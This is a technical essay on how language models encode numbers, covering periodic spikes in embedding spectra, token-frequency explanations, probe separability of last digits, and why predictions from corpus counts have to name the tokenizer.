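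Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, measured how often the numbers from 1 to 99 appear in books in six languages. Frequency falls roughly as $1/n^2$, with some numbers peaking above that trend. In English, divisibility by 10 adds 1.13 to a number's log frequency, divisibility by 5 adds 0.40, divisibility by 3 adds 0.13 and divisibility by 2 adds 0.12. Divisibility by 7 has no significant effect.

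These coefficients are enough to estimate the peaks. A yes-or-no pattern that marks every tenth number contributes a tenth of its height to each of the periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. Marking every fifth number contributes a fifth to periods 5 and 5/2, and marking every second number contributes a half to period 2. The contributions to log frequency are therefore

| Period | From divisibility by 10 | From divisibility by 5 or 2 | Total |
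|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.113 | none | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.113 | 0.080 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 0.113 | 0.060 | 0.173 |

The value for period 3 is 0.043, so its peak should be much weaker. These values assume that the pattern below 100 continues up to 999. The actual token counts also include pieces of longer numbers.

To test whether frequencies alone could produce spikes in a trained model, Fu and colleagues changed the training text. They trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. All their natural-text experiments used the Llama 3 tokenizer. In the version called Unigram Replace, they replaced every number token with an independent random draw from the overall distribution of number tokens. This roughly preserved how often each number token appeared but removed its connection to the surrounding text, so a page about the year 1945 could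 contain any numbers.

The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 remained almost unchanged, while linear probes for remainders fell to chance accuracy. So token frequencies alone can produce the spikes, although co-occurrence may add to them in normal text.

The theory of Karkada and colleagues doesn't predict this result. After the replacement, any two numbers, such as 347 and 348, are equally likely to appear next to a given word, once their frequencies are divided out. All numbers therefore have the same row in $M$, apart from sampling noise, so the theory would give them all the same embedding, and the spectrum would have no spikes.

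The output layer offers a likely explanation. A model scores the number $n$ as the next token by taking the dot product of a hidden state $h$ with the output vector for $n$. To match a distribution in which $n$ has probability $p_n$, the scores must satisfy

$$h \cdot e(n) = \log p_n + \text{constant}$$

so $e(n)$ needs a component that follows log frequency, complete with its periodic peaks. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) derives such a component mathematically and locates it in trained models, where changing a few dimensions along its direction shifts the output probabilities.

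Fu and colleagues' models use one matrix for both input and output, so this component also appears in the input embeddings. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) finds that the output layer dominates the training of shared matrices. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model with separate matrices, the input embeddings had barely moved from their random starting values after 20 billion tokens. Repeating Unigram Replace with separate matrices would show whether the input embeddings still develop spikes when the output layer doesn't shape them directly.

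### Why a spike doesn't guarantee a readable last digit

Fu and colleagues' theorem explains how spikes can survive while the probes fail. Group the numbers by their remainder $r$ on division by $T$, and let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of each group and $\mu$ the overall average. The total power at multiples of $1/T$, the same $\Phi_T$ as in the addition experiments, is then

$$\Phi_T = \frac{N}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2$$

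For $T = 10$, this measures how far apart the average embeddings for the ten last digits are. It doesn't depend on how widely the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit scatter around their average, and that scatter can make the groups overlap.

The first part of the theorem covers the case $\Phi_T = 0$, where all the group averages coincide. Logistic regression, the probe in these experiments, then fits best by ignoring the embedding, so it stays at chance. The theorem states this for every linear probe, which is too strong, because another linear boundary could still beat chance if the groups have differently shaped distributions. The condition $\Phi_T \neq 0$ requires only some power at these frequencies, not a visible peak.

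For the second part, Fu and colleagues construct embeddings with a single coordinate:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\left\lfloor\frac{n}{T}\right\rfloor$$

With $T = 10$, the first term contains the last digit and the second contains the number formed by the other digits. For 347, these are 7 and 34. $A$ alone determines $\Phi_{10}$, because the second term has the same average for every last digit. However, increasing $B$ spreads out the numbers that share a last digit. The table shows three choices of $B$ for the numbers from 0 to 999, with $A = 1$.

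| $B$ | Embedding of 347 | Power at period 10 compared with neighbouring frequencies | Best possible accuracy for the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.034 | 100 million times | 100% |
| 1 | 41 | 100 times | 10.9% |
| 10 | 347 | about the same | 10.9% |

With $B = 0.001$, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, so a probe can easily separate them from the rest. With $B = 1$, ten numbers share the value 41: 329, 338, 347, 356, 365, 374, 383, 392, 401 and 410. Each has a different last digit, so any probe can classify only one correctly. The accuracy slightly exceeds 10% because fewer numbers share the values near the two ends. With $B = 10$, the embedding is the number itself. A linear probe can divide the number line into at most ten intervals, and within any long interval all last digits are equally common.

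The proof uses values of $B$ above $9A$, where the power at period 10 is at most 23% higher than at neighbouring frequencies, which is hardly a spike. The middle row shows that the conclusion also holds when the peak is obvious.

Real embeddings have many coordinates, so a probe can avoid directions with a lot of scatter if other directions also encode the last digit. In Unigram Replace, there may be no such directions. Frequency is a single quantity that combines roundness with size, much as $e(n)$ combines the last digit with the other digits, and it barely distinguishes a last digit of 3 from a last digit of 7.

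### What nearby text and other numbers contribute

Fu and colleagues also removed some kinds of co-occurrence and kept others. All the models in the table are transformers trained with the Muon optimizer. The scores are Cohen's kappa for the last digit, in percent, averaged over 30 probe fits.

| Training condition | What the model can learn from | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Everything | 85.4 |
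| At most 8 number tokens per segment | Text and a few other numbers | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Nearby text and numbers | 72.0 |
| At most 2 number tokens per segment | Text and one other number | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | Close neighbours | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | Very close neighbours | 47.4 |
| At most 1 number token per segment | Text only | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | The preceding token only | 40.6 |
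| Swap Numbers | Sequences of numbers, in unrelated text | 28.8 |
| Unigram Replace | Frequencies only | about 0 |

In the segment conditions, the researchers left the text unchanged but blocked attention between segments. In Swap Numbers, they replaced only the number tokens, in order, with a continuous run of number tokens from elsewhere in the corpus. The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every condition.

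Text alone gives a kappa of 45.0, which corresponds to naming the last digit correctly about half the time. Phrases such as "nearly 100" mark round numbers, which could explain part of this. But a probe that recognized only multiples of 10 would reach a kappa of 11, and one that also recognized numbers ending in 5 would reach 22. Ordinary text must therefore contain clues to other last digits too. Fu and colleagues don't identify which words or phrases provide them.

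Other numbers also contribute. Swap Numbers removes the link between numbers and their surrounding text but still reaches 28.8, and allowing eight number tokens per segment instead of one raises the score from 45.0 to 77.2. The second comparison probably overstates the effect of other numbers, because segments limited to one number token are also shorter, and the results for windows show that a shorter context lowers the score by itself. A cleaner test would keep segment length the same and hide the other numbers from the model.

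On the original text, kappa was 96.1% for division by 2, 34.9% for division by 4, and near chance for 3, 7 and 9. Separate vectors for each digit could reach 73% for division by 4, so these small models could have scored 34.9% without representing the tens and units digits jointly. The released Llama 3 models do represent the two digits jointly.

The score for remainders on division by 5 was only 63.5%, although the last digit determines the remainder. A kappa of 85.4% for the last digit means an accuracy of about 87%, so converting each predicted digit to its remainder would be right at least 87% of the time, for a kappa of about 84%. The information is in the embedding, but a linear probe for 5 apparently can't reliably use a single weighted sum to put numbers ending in 3 and 8, for example, into one class.

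Readable remainders may also help with later learning. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on Unigram Replace. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the remainders, because the random numbers in Unigram Replace also prevent a model from learning which numbers are large or small.

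### The same text in different architectures

Training on the same text doesn't guarantee the same result. Fu and colleagues trained two recurrent models, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, on the original text. Both models process tokens in order and keep a running memory instead of using attention. The table gives kappa for the last digit with each optimizer.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
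| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

All six combinations had nearly the same Fourier spectrum. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had even stronger spikes when trained with AdamW, but its probe accuracy stayed near chance. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

The scatter within groups explains the contrast. The LSTM had more power at the multiples of 1/10 than the transformer, but along the direction that best separates last digits, its ratio of between-group to within-group variation was about a hundred times smaller. Its spectrum also closely resembled that of the raw token frequencies, so Fu and colleagues suggest that its number embeddings contain little besides token frequency.

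They then gave the LSTM residual connections, so that each layer adds to the existing hidden state, as in a transformer. Kappa rose to 39% for the last digit and 85% for whether a number is odd or even. The training text had contained the necessary co-occurrences, but the original LSTM hadn't used them to represent digits in a readable form.

### Which counts predict which property

Single-token frequencies predict the spikes, which persist in every model trained on natural text, regardless of how the co-occurrences change. The spikes are therefore a poor test of theories about co-occurrence.

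How well the last digit can be read from a number's embedding depends on how the number co-occurs with text and with other numbers. Simple pair counts are enough to recover the digit partly. Fu and colleagues trained word2vec on the same 10 billion tokens, along with PPMI, a method that builds embeddings from a matrix much like $M$ but sets its negative entries to zero. The kappa for the last digit was 29.3% with word2vec and 27.1% with PPMI. The theory of Karkada and colleagues describes models of this kind, so the pair counts must contain some regularity tied to last digits that a smooth kernel leaves out.

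Longer or more complex contexts don't fully explain the gap between these scores and the transformer's 85.4%. A transformer restricted to windows of two tokens still reaches 40.6% using only adjacent pairs. Word2vec and PPMI usually ignore word order and pool all the words in a window, which may blur distinctions that adjacent pairs preserve.

The theory could be tested on numbers without training another language model. Researchers would compute $M$ for the thousand number tokens, average its entries by distance, and look for bumps at multiples of 10. They could then remove the bumps, rebuild the embeddings, and remeasure the last-digit score. If the score fell to chance, regular spacing between numbers would be the source of the readable digits. If it didn't, the information would have to come from elsewhere, most likely the surrounding words, which can also keep the months on a circle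 when direct co-occurrences between months are missing. Either result would apply to counts made with one tokenizer, since the tokenizer determines which strings are treated as numbers.

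## Does a corpus-count prediction have to name the tokenizer?

An example corpus contains four numbers, 7, 12, 1234 and 2024, each in its own sentence. The table shows four ways of counting them.

| Unit counted | Units in the corpus | Different units | Most frequent | Adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 7; 1 \| 2; 1 \| 2 \| 3 \| 4; 2 \| 0 \| 2 \| 4 | 6 | 2, four times | 7 |
| Chunks of three from the left (Llama 3) | 7; 12; 123 \| 4; 202 \| 4 | 5 | 4, twice | 2 |
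| Chunks of three from the right | 7; 12; 1 \| 234; 2 \| 024 | 6 | none repeats | 2 |
| Written numbers | 7; 12; 1234; 2024 | 4 | none repeats | 0 |

Under Llama 3's tokenizer, the most frequent number token is 4, although the number 4 never occurs in the corpus. The tokens 123 and 202 also never occur there as whole numbers. The table has no row for GPT-2 because finding out how it splits 1234 and 2024 would require running its tokenizer.

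The tokenizer also changes the co-occurrence matrix. The block for numbers has 10 rows with a single-digit tokenizer and 1000 with Llama 3's. If the matrix counts written numbers instead of tokens, the researcher chooses how many rows to keep. The entries also change meaning. No two numbers share a sentence in this example, so counting written numbers gives no pairs. Counting single-digit tokens gives seven, all within numbers, and 2 and 0 are neighbours only because of how people write 2024. In ordinary text, an entry for two digit tokens mixes the spelling of numbers with the quantities that people mention together, but the co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues concerns only the quantities.

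### Where leading digits, rounding and years end up

In many collections of numbers, the leading digit follows Benford's law:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Benford's law predicts that about 30% of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Shao and colleagues found that digit frequencies in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte training corpus, closely match this law.

For four-digit numbers that follow Benford's law exactly, a leading 1 is 6.6 times as common as a leading 9. A single-digit tokenizer uses the same tokens in all four positions, and the later digits are nearly uniform, so its token 1 is only 1.9 times as common as its token 9. Llama 3's tokenizer splits the same numbers into a three-digit chunk and a last digit. The chunk's frequency falls smoothly by a factor of ten from 100 to 999, with no peak at period 10, and the last digits are almost equally common.

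Rounding can produce such peaks. *Benford's Law* (2013), a study of numbers in textbook exercises and multiple-choice tests, reports that rounding to three or more significant digits leaves the leading digits almost unchanged. Rounding to one makes 2 more common than 1, since everything from 1.5 to 2.5 becomes 2. For longer numbers, the tokenizer determines which tokens absorb the rounding:

| Rounded number | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
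|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 120 \| 0 | 1 \| 200 |
| 12000 | 120 \| 00 | 12 \| 000 |
| 120000 | 120 \| 000 | 120 \| 000 |

Cutting from the left always gives a first chunk that is a multiple of 10. Cutting from the right splits 1200 into 1 and 200, a multiple of 100, and splits 12000 into two tokens that add nothing to the counts of round numbers from 10 to 990. Extra multiples of 10 raise the peaks at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. Extra multiples of 100 also raise the peaks at periods 100, 50 and 20.

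The direction in which a tokenizer groups digits also affects which tokens years count toward. Grouping in threes from the left splits every year from 1900 to 2029 into one of thirteen chunks, 190 to 202, followed by a single digit. With grouping from the right, 1945 adds to the count of 945, and 2024 adds to the count of the string 024.

### The case for naming it

A token count is undefined without a tokenizer, so any prediction based on token counts has to name one. If the tokenizer's vocabulary was learned, the corpus it was learned from also matters. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that such a tokenizer carries information about text before any model is trained. For example, GPT-2's number tokens reflect which digit strings were common in the corpus used to build its vocabulary.

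The periods themselves can also depend on the tokenizer. A table of ten digit embeddings has no room for a period-100 circle, so a prediction of one can't be tested there. A prediction of a peak at period 10 has a different problem. Suppose the ten digit vectors lie evenly along a straight line, with no circle at all. The power at frequency $k/10$ is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sin^2(\pi k/10)}$$

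and 63% of the total falls at period 10, compared with 22% for unstructured vectors. The slowest wave that fits into ten points has period 10, so any smooth trend in size shows up there.

A smooth co-occurrence kernel therefore predicts no peak at period 10 for Llama 3's thousand number tokens, but it predicts that period 10 is the strongest component for Mistral's ten digit tokens. Someone who stated the prediction without naming the tokenizer could count either result as a success.

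### The case against naming it

Researchers can count written numbers instead of tokens. Karkada and colleagues split Wikipedia at spaces and kept the 25,000 most frequent words, so 1945 was a single word. Their counts ignored the tokenizer of Gemma 2 2B, which has no token for any year, but still predicted the curve that years form in the model's hidden states.

The counted unit can even be longer than a word. When the corpus was recounted with phrases such as "January 1" treated as single words, the 365 dates formed the curves that the theory predicts for a closed loop. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also counts words instead of tokens, but it keeps only runs of letters, so its counts can include "seven" but not "7".

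Second, the geometry may not depend on the exact counts. Karkada and colleagues set every co-occurrence between two months to the value expected if the months were unrelated, which makes the corresponding entries of $M$ zero. They then built 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the co-occurrences they had erased.

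The paper describes this kind of change as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. Actually deleting those sentences would have a stronger effect, because it would push the entries towards −2, the lowest possible value.

The proposed explanation is a latent variable, a quantity that the text doesn't state but that influences which words occur. For months it is the time of year. Suppose word $i$ is most common at time $t_i$, so that its probability at time $t$ is

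$$P(i \mid t) = P_i\,[1 + g(t - t_i)]$$

where $g$ peaks at 0 and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)]$$

Here $K(\Delta)$ is the product of $g$ at two moments $\Delta$ apart, averaged over the year. The formula holds for "ski" and "December" as well as for two months. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words. The month block has only 144 entries, each between −2 and 2, so setting them to zero can shift an eigenvalue by at most 24. With enough seasonal words, this barely changes the leading waves.

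Karkada and colleagues checked this using only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with no information about pairs of months. They recovered the correct order of the months. Using the number words "one" to "seventeen" in place of the seasonal words didn't work, since numbers have no season.

For numbers, the argument would be that a quantity's size or last digit influences many ordinary words, and that these words determine the geometry regardless of which number tokens the tokenizer has.

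Evidence also suggests that number representations stay similar when the tokenizer or written form changes. Base-10 digit probes work about equally well on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, despite their different tokenizers. Levy and Geva suggest that this comes from the training text, where a number's digits are often useful to the model. In *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026), numerals and number words occupied separate regions of the models' vector space, but the numbers from 1 to 9 kept a consistent order in both forms. This arrangement also matched across model families far better than chance.

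### What the robustness result covers

Counting written numbers avoids the model's tokenizer but still requires a rule for splitting text. Karkada and colleagues deleted numerals with commas or decimal points, so their count includes 1234 but not 1,234. They also replaced hyphens and dashes with spaces, which splits "1914–18" into 1914 and 18 and counts 18 where the writer meant 1918. A cutoff at 25,000 words may also omit rarer numbers, much as GPT-2's merges do. Because these choices affect the counts, anyone making a prediction from written numbers has to state them, just as anyone making a prediction from tokens has to name the tokenizer.

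The definition of an eigenvector shows why the latent-variable argument works for months but not for a change of tokenizer. It gives the coordinate of word $i$ on wave $\mu$ as

$$\Phi_{i\mu} = \frac{1}{\lambda_\mu}\sum_j M_{ij}\,\Phi_{j\mu}$$

The prediction for a token is a weighted sum over the whole vocabulary. Erasing the counts for pairs of months removes 12 of the 25,000 terms for January. A new tokenizer can change nearly all the terms for a number token, because it changes which pieces of text count as occurrences of that token. In Llama 3, the counts for the token 202 include both the number 202 and every year from 2020 to 2029. The token's place on the size wave may therefore change even if the wave itself survives.

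The word "May" is an example of this pooling, because its counts combine the month with the verb. Karkada and colleagues found its word embedding out of place and left it out when they computed the months' main directions. In Gemma 2 2B, May was also out of place in every layer when the prompt was the bare word, but the distortion faded from layer to layer when the prompt was "The month of the year is May". Context can therefore undo the pooling in hidden states, though it can't change the stored embedding.

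The size of the number block also limits the guarantee. Erasing the pairs among a thousand number tokens changes a million entries instead of 144, and the bound on the shift rises from 24 to 2,000. The guarantee then holds only if far more words depend on the same property. Many words tend to appear with large or small quantities, but it is less clear which ones tend to appear with a last digit of 3 or 7. Some such words must exist, because a model can partly learn last digits from text with only one number in view.

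The tokenizer's effects are visible even in hidden states. Karkada and colleagues found extra similarity in Gemma 2 2B between years that share their last one or two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, which their counts of whole years didn't predict. They attribute it to the tokenizer splitting years into digits. For US states, they dropped the strongest direction in the model's vectors because it mainly separated two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

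This explanation could be tested directly by giving the same prompts to models with other tokenizers. Llama 3 splits 1735 into 173 and 5, so it has the same last token as 1745 and 1835. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the right gives 1735, 1835 and 1935 different last tokens: 735, 835 and 935. If the extra similarity comes from shared final tokens, it should largely disappear in models with that kind of tokenizer.

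The agreement between Mistral and Llama 3 is weaker support than it seems, because the probes can succeed on unstructured digit vectors. Both tokenizers also split numbers only between decimal digits, so neither would disrupt a base-10 code. The match between numerals and number words covers only 1 to 9, and every tokenizer discussed here has a token for each of those digits.

Predictions about embeddings therefore have to name the tokenizer. Predictions about hidden states can use counts of written numbers, provided the test separates the effect of shared tokens from the effect of the counts.

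### Models that could test this

No published study seems to have trained language models on one natural corpus with several tokenizers and compared how they represent numbers. Fu and colleagues used Llama 3's tokenizer in all their experiments that trained on text, and swapped tokenizers only in experiments on addition problems. But two groups have released models that would allow the comparison without new training.

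For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters that differ only in their tokenizers. The tokenizers include those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o, as well as those of Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Phi-3, which split numbers into single digits. Their benchmark tests how well the models cope with typos, odd formatting and similar changes to the text.

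Two features of the training matter for geometry. Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, so models with longer tokens were trained on more text. This came to 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's tokenizer and 100 gigabytes with a tokenizer that reads single bytes. Altıntaş and colleagues also gave tokens shared by several vocabularies the same starting vectors. If the input embeddings moved little during training, two models could have similar number vectors because they started with the same ones. Comparing the vectors before and after training would reveal this.

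Meister trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with 46 tokenizer configurations and scored them on text prediction, grammar, mathematics and code. The custom tokenizers all have about 128,000 entries. Some group digits in threes from the left and others from the right, but they use the same merging algorithm, so comparing them isolates the effect of grouping direction. Five tokenizers built with another algorithm, UnigramLM, learned no token longer than one digit, so any difference between them and the rest could come from the algorithm or the treatment of digits.

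Any such comparison needs a measure that doesn't favour one tokenizer, as *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* stresses for comparisons of models in general. Probing embeddings for the last digit doesn't meet this requirement, because a model that tokenizes each digit separately has only one embedding per digit. Probing hidden states at the last token of the same written numbers is fairer, although the single-digit model still receives the last digit as a separate token.

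### What a testable prediction has to state

- The unit counted, meaning either a named tokenizer, including the direction of its cuts, or a rule for written numbers that covers commas, decimals and ranges.
- The layer and the position. The hidden state at the end of a number that a model has just read can differ from the state just before it writes an answer. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the latter contains only what the next output token requires.
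- The number range and the periods, and whether the chosen table or range can contain them.
- Whether the claim concerns spikes or separability, and with which probe. The LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained had strong spikes, yet linear probes on its embeddings stayed near chance.

For a single-digit tokenizer, a peak at period 100 in hidden states is too easy a prediction, because a model that merely copies the tens digit forward produces one. Remainders on division by 4 are a harder test. The Summer Olympics and US presidential elections normally fall in years divisible by 4, so written years four apart should share more context than their distance alone suggests. If the counts confirm this, a linear probe on a middle layer of Gemma 2, at the last digit of the years from 1800 to 1999, should predict the remainder with a kappa above 73%, the most a probe could reach if the model only coded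 each digit separately. The probe should read the years in neutral sentences, such as "In the year 1936", and must be tested on years it hasn't seen. A kappa at or below 73% would count against the prediction.

Meister's models allow a test for three-digit tokenizers. Token counts for 0 to 999, taken from the same text with numbers split from the left and from the right, should differ in the ratio of the period-20 peak's height to the period-10 peak's. Rounding alone would make this ratio higher when numbers are split from the right. If token frequencies cause the spikes, the ratio should differ in the same direction between the two models' embedding tables. The prediction fails if the ratio differs between the counts but not between the embeddings.

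GPT-2 has single tokens for 298 of the numbers from 521 to 999 and splits the other 181. A linear probe for the tens digit, which has period 100, could be trained on a middle layer's hidden states for the 298 single-token numbers, then tested on that layer at the last token of the 181 split numbers. If the geometry of the hidden states follows written numbers, the probe should work equally well on both groups. A large drop in accuracy on the split numbers would mean that GPT-2 encodes 710, which has its own token, differently from 711, which doesn't, even though they are consecutive.
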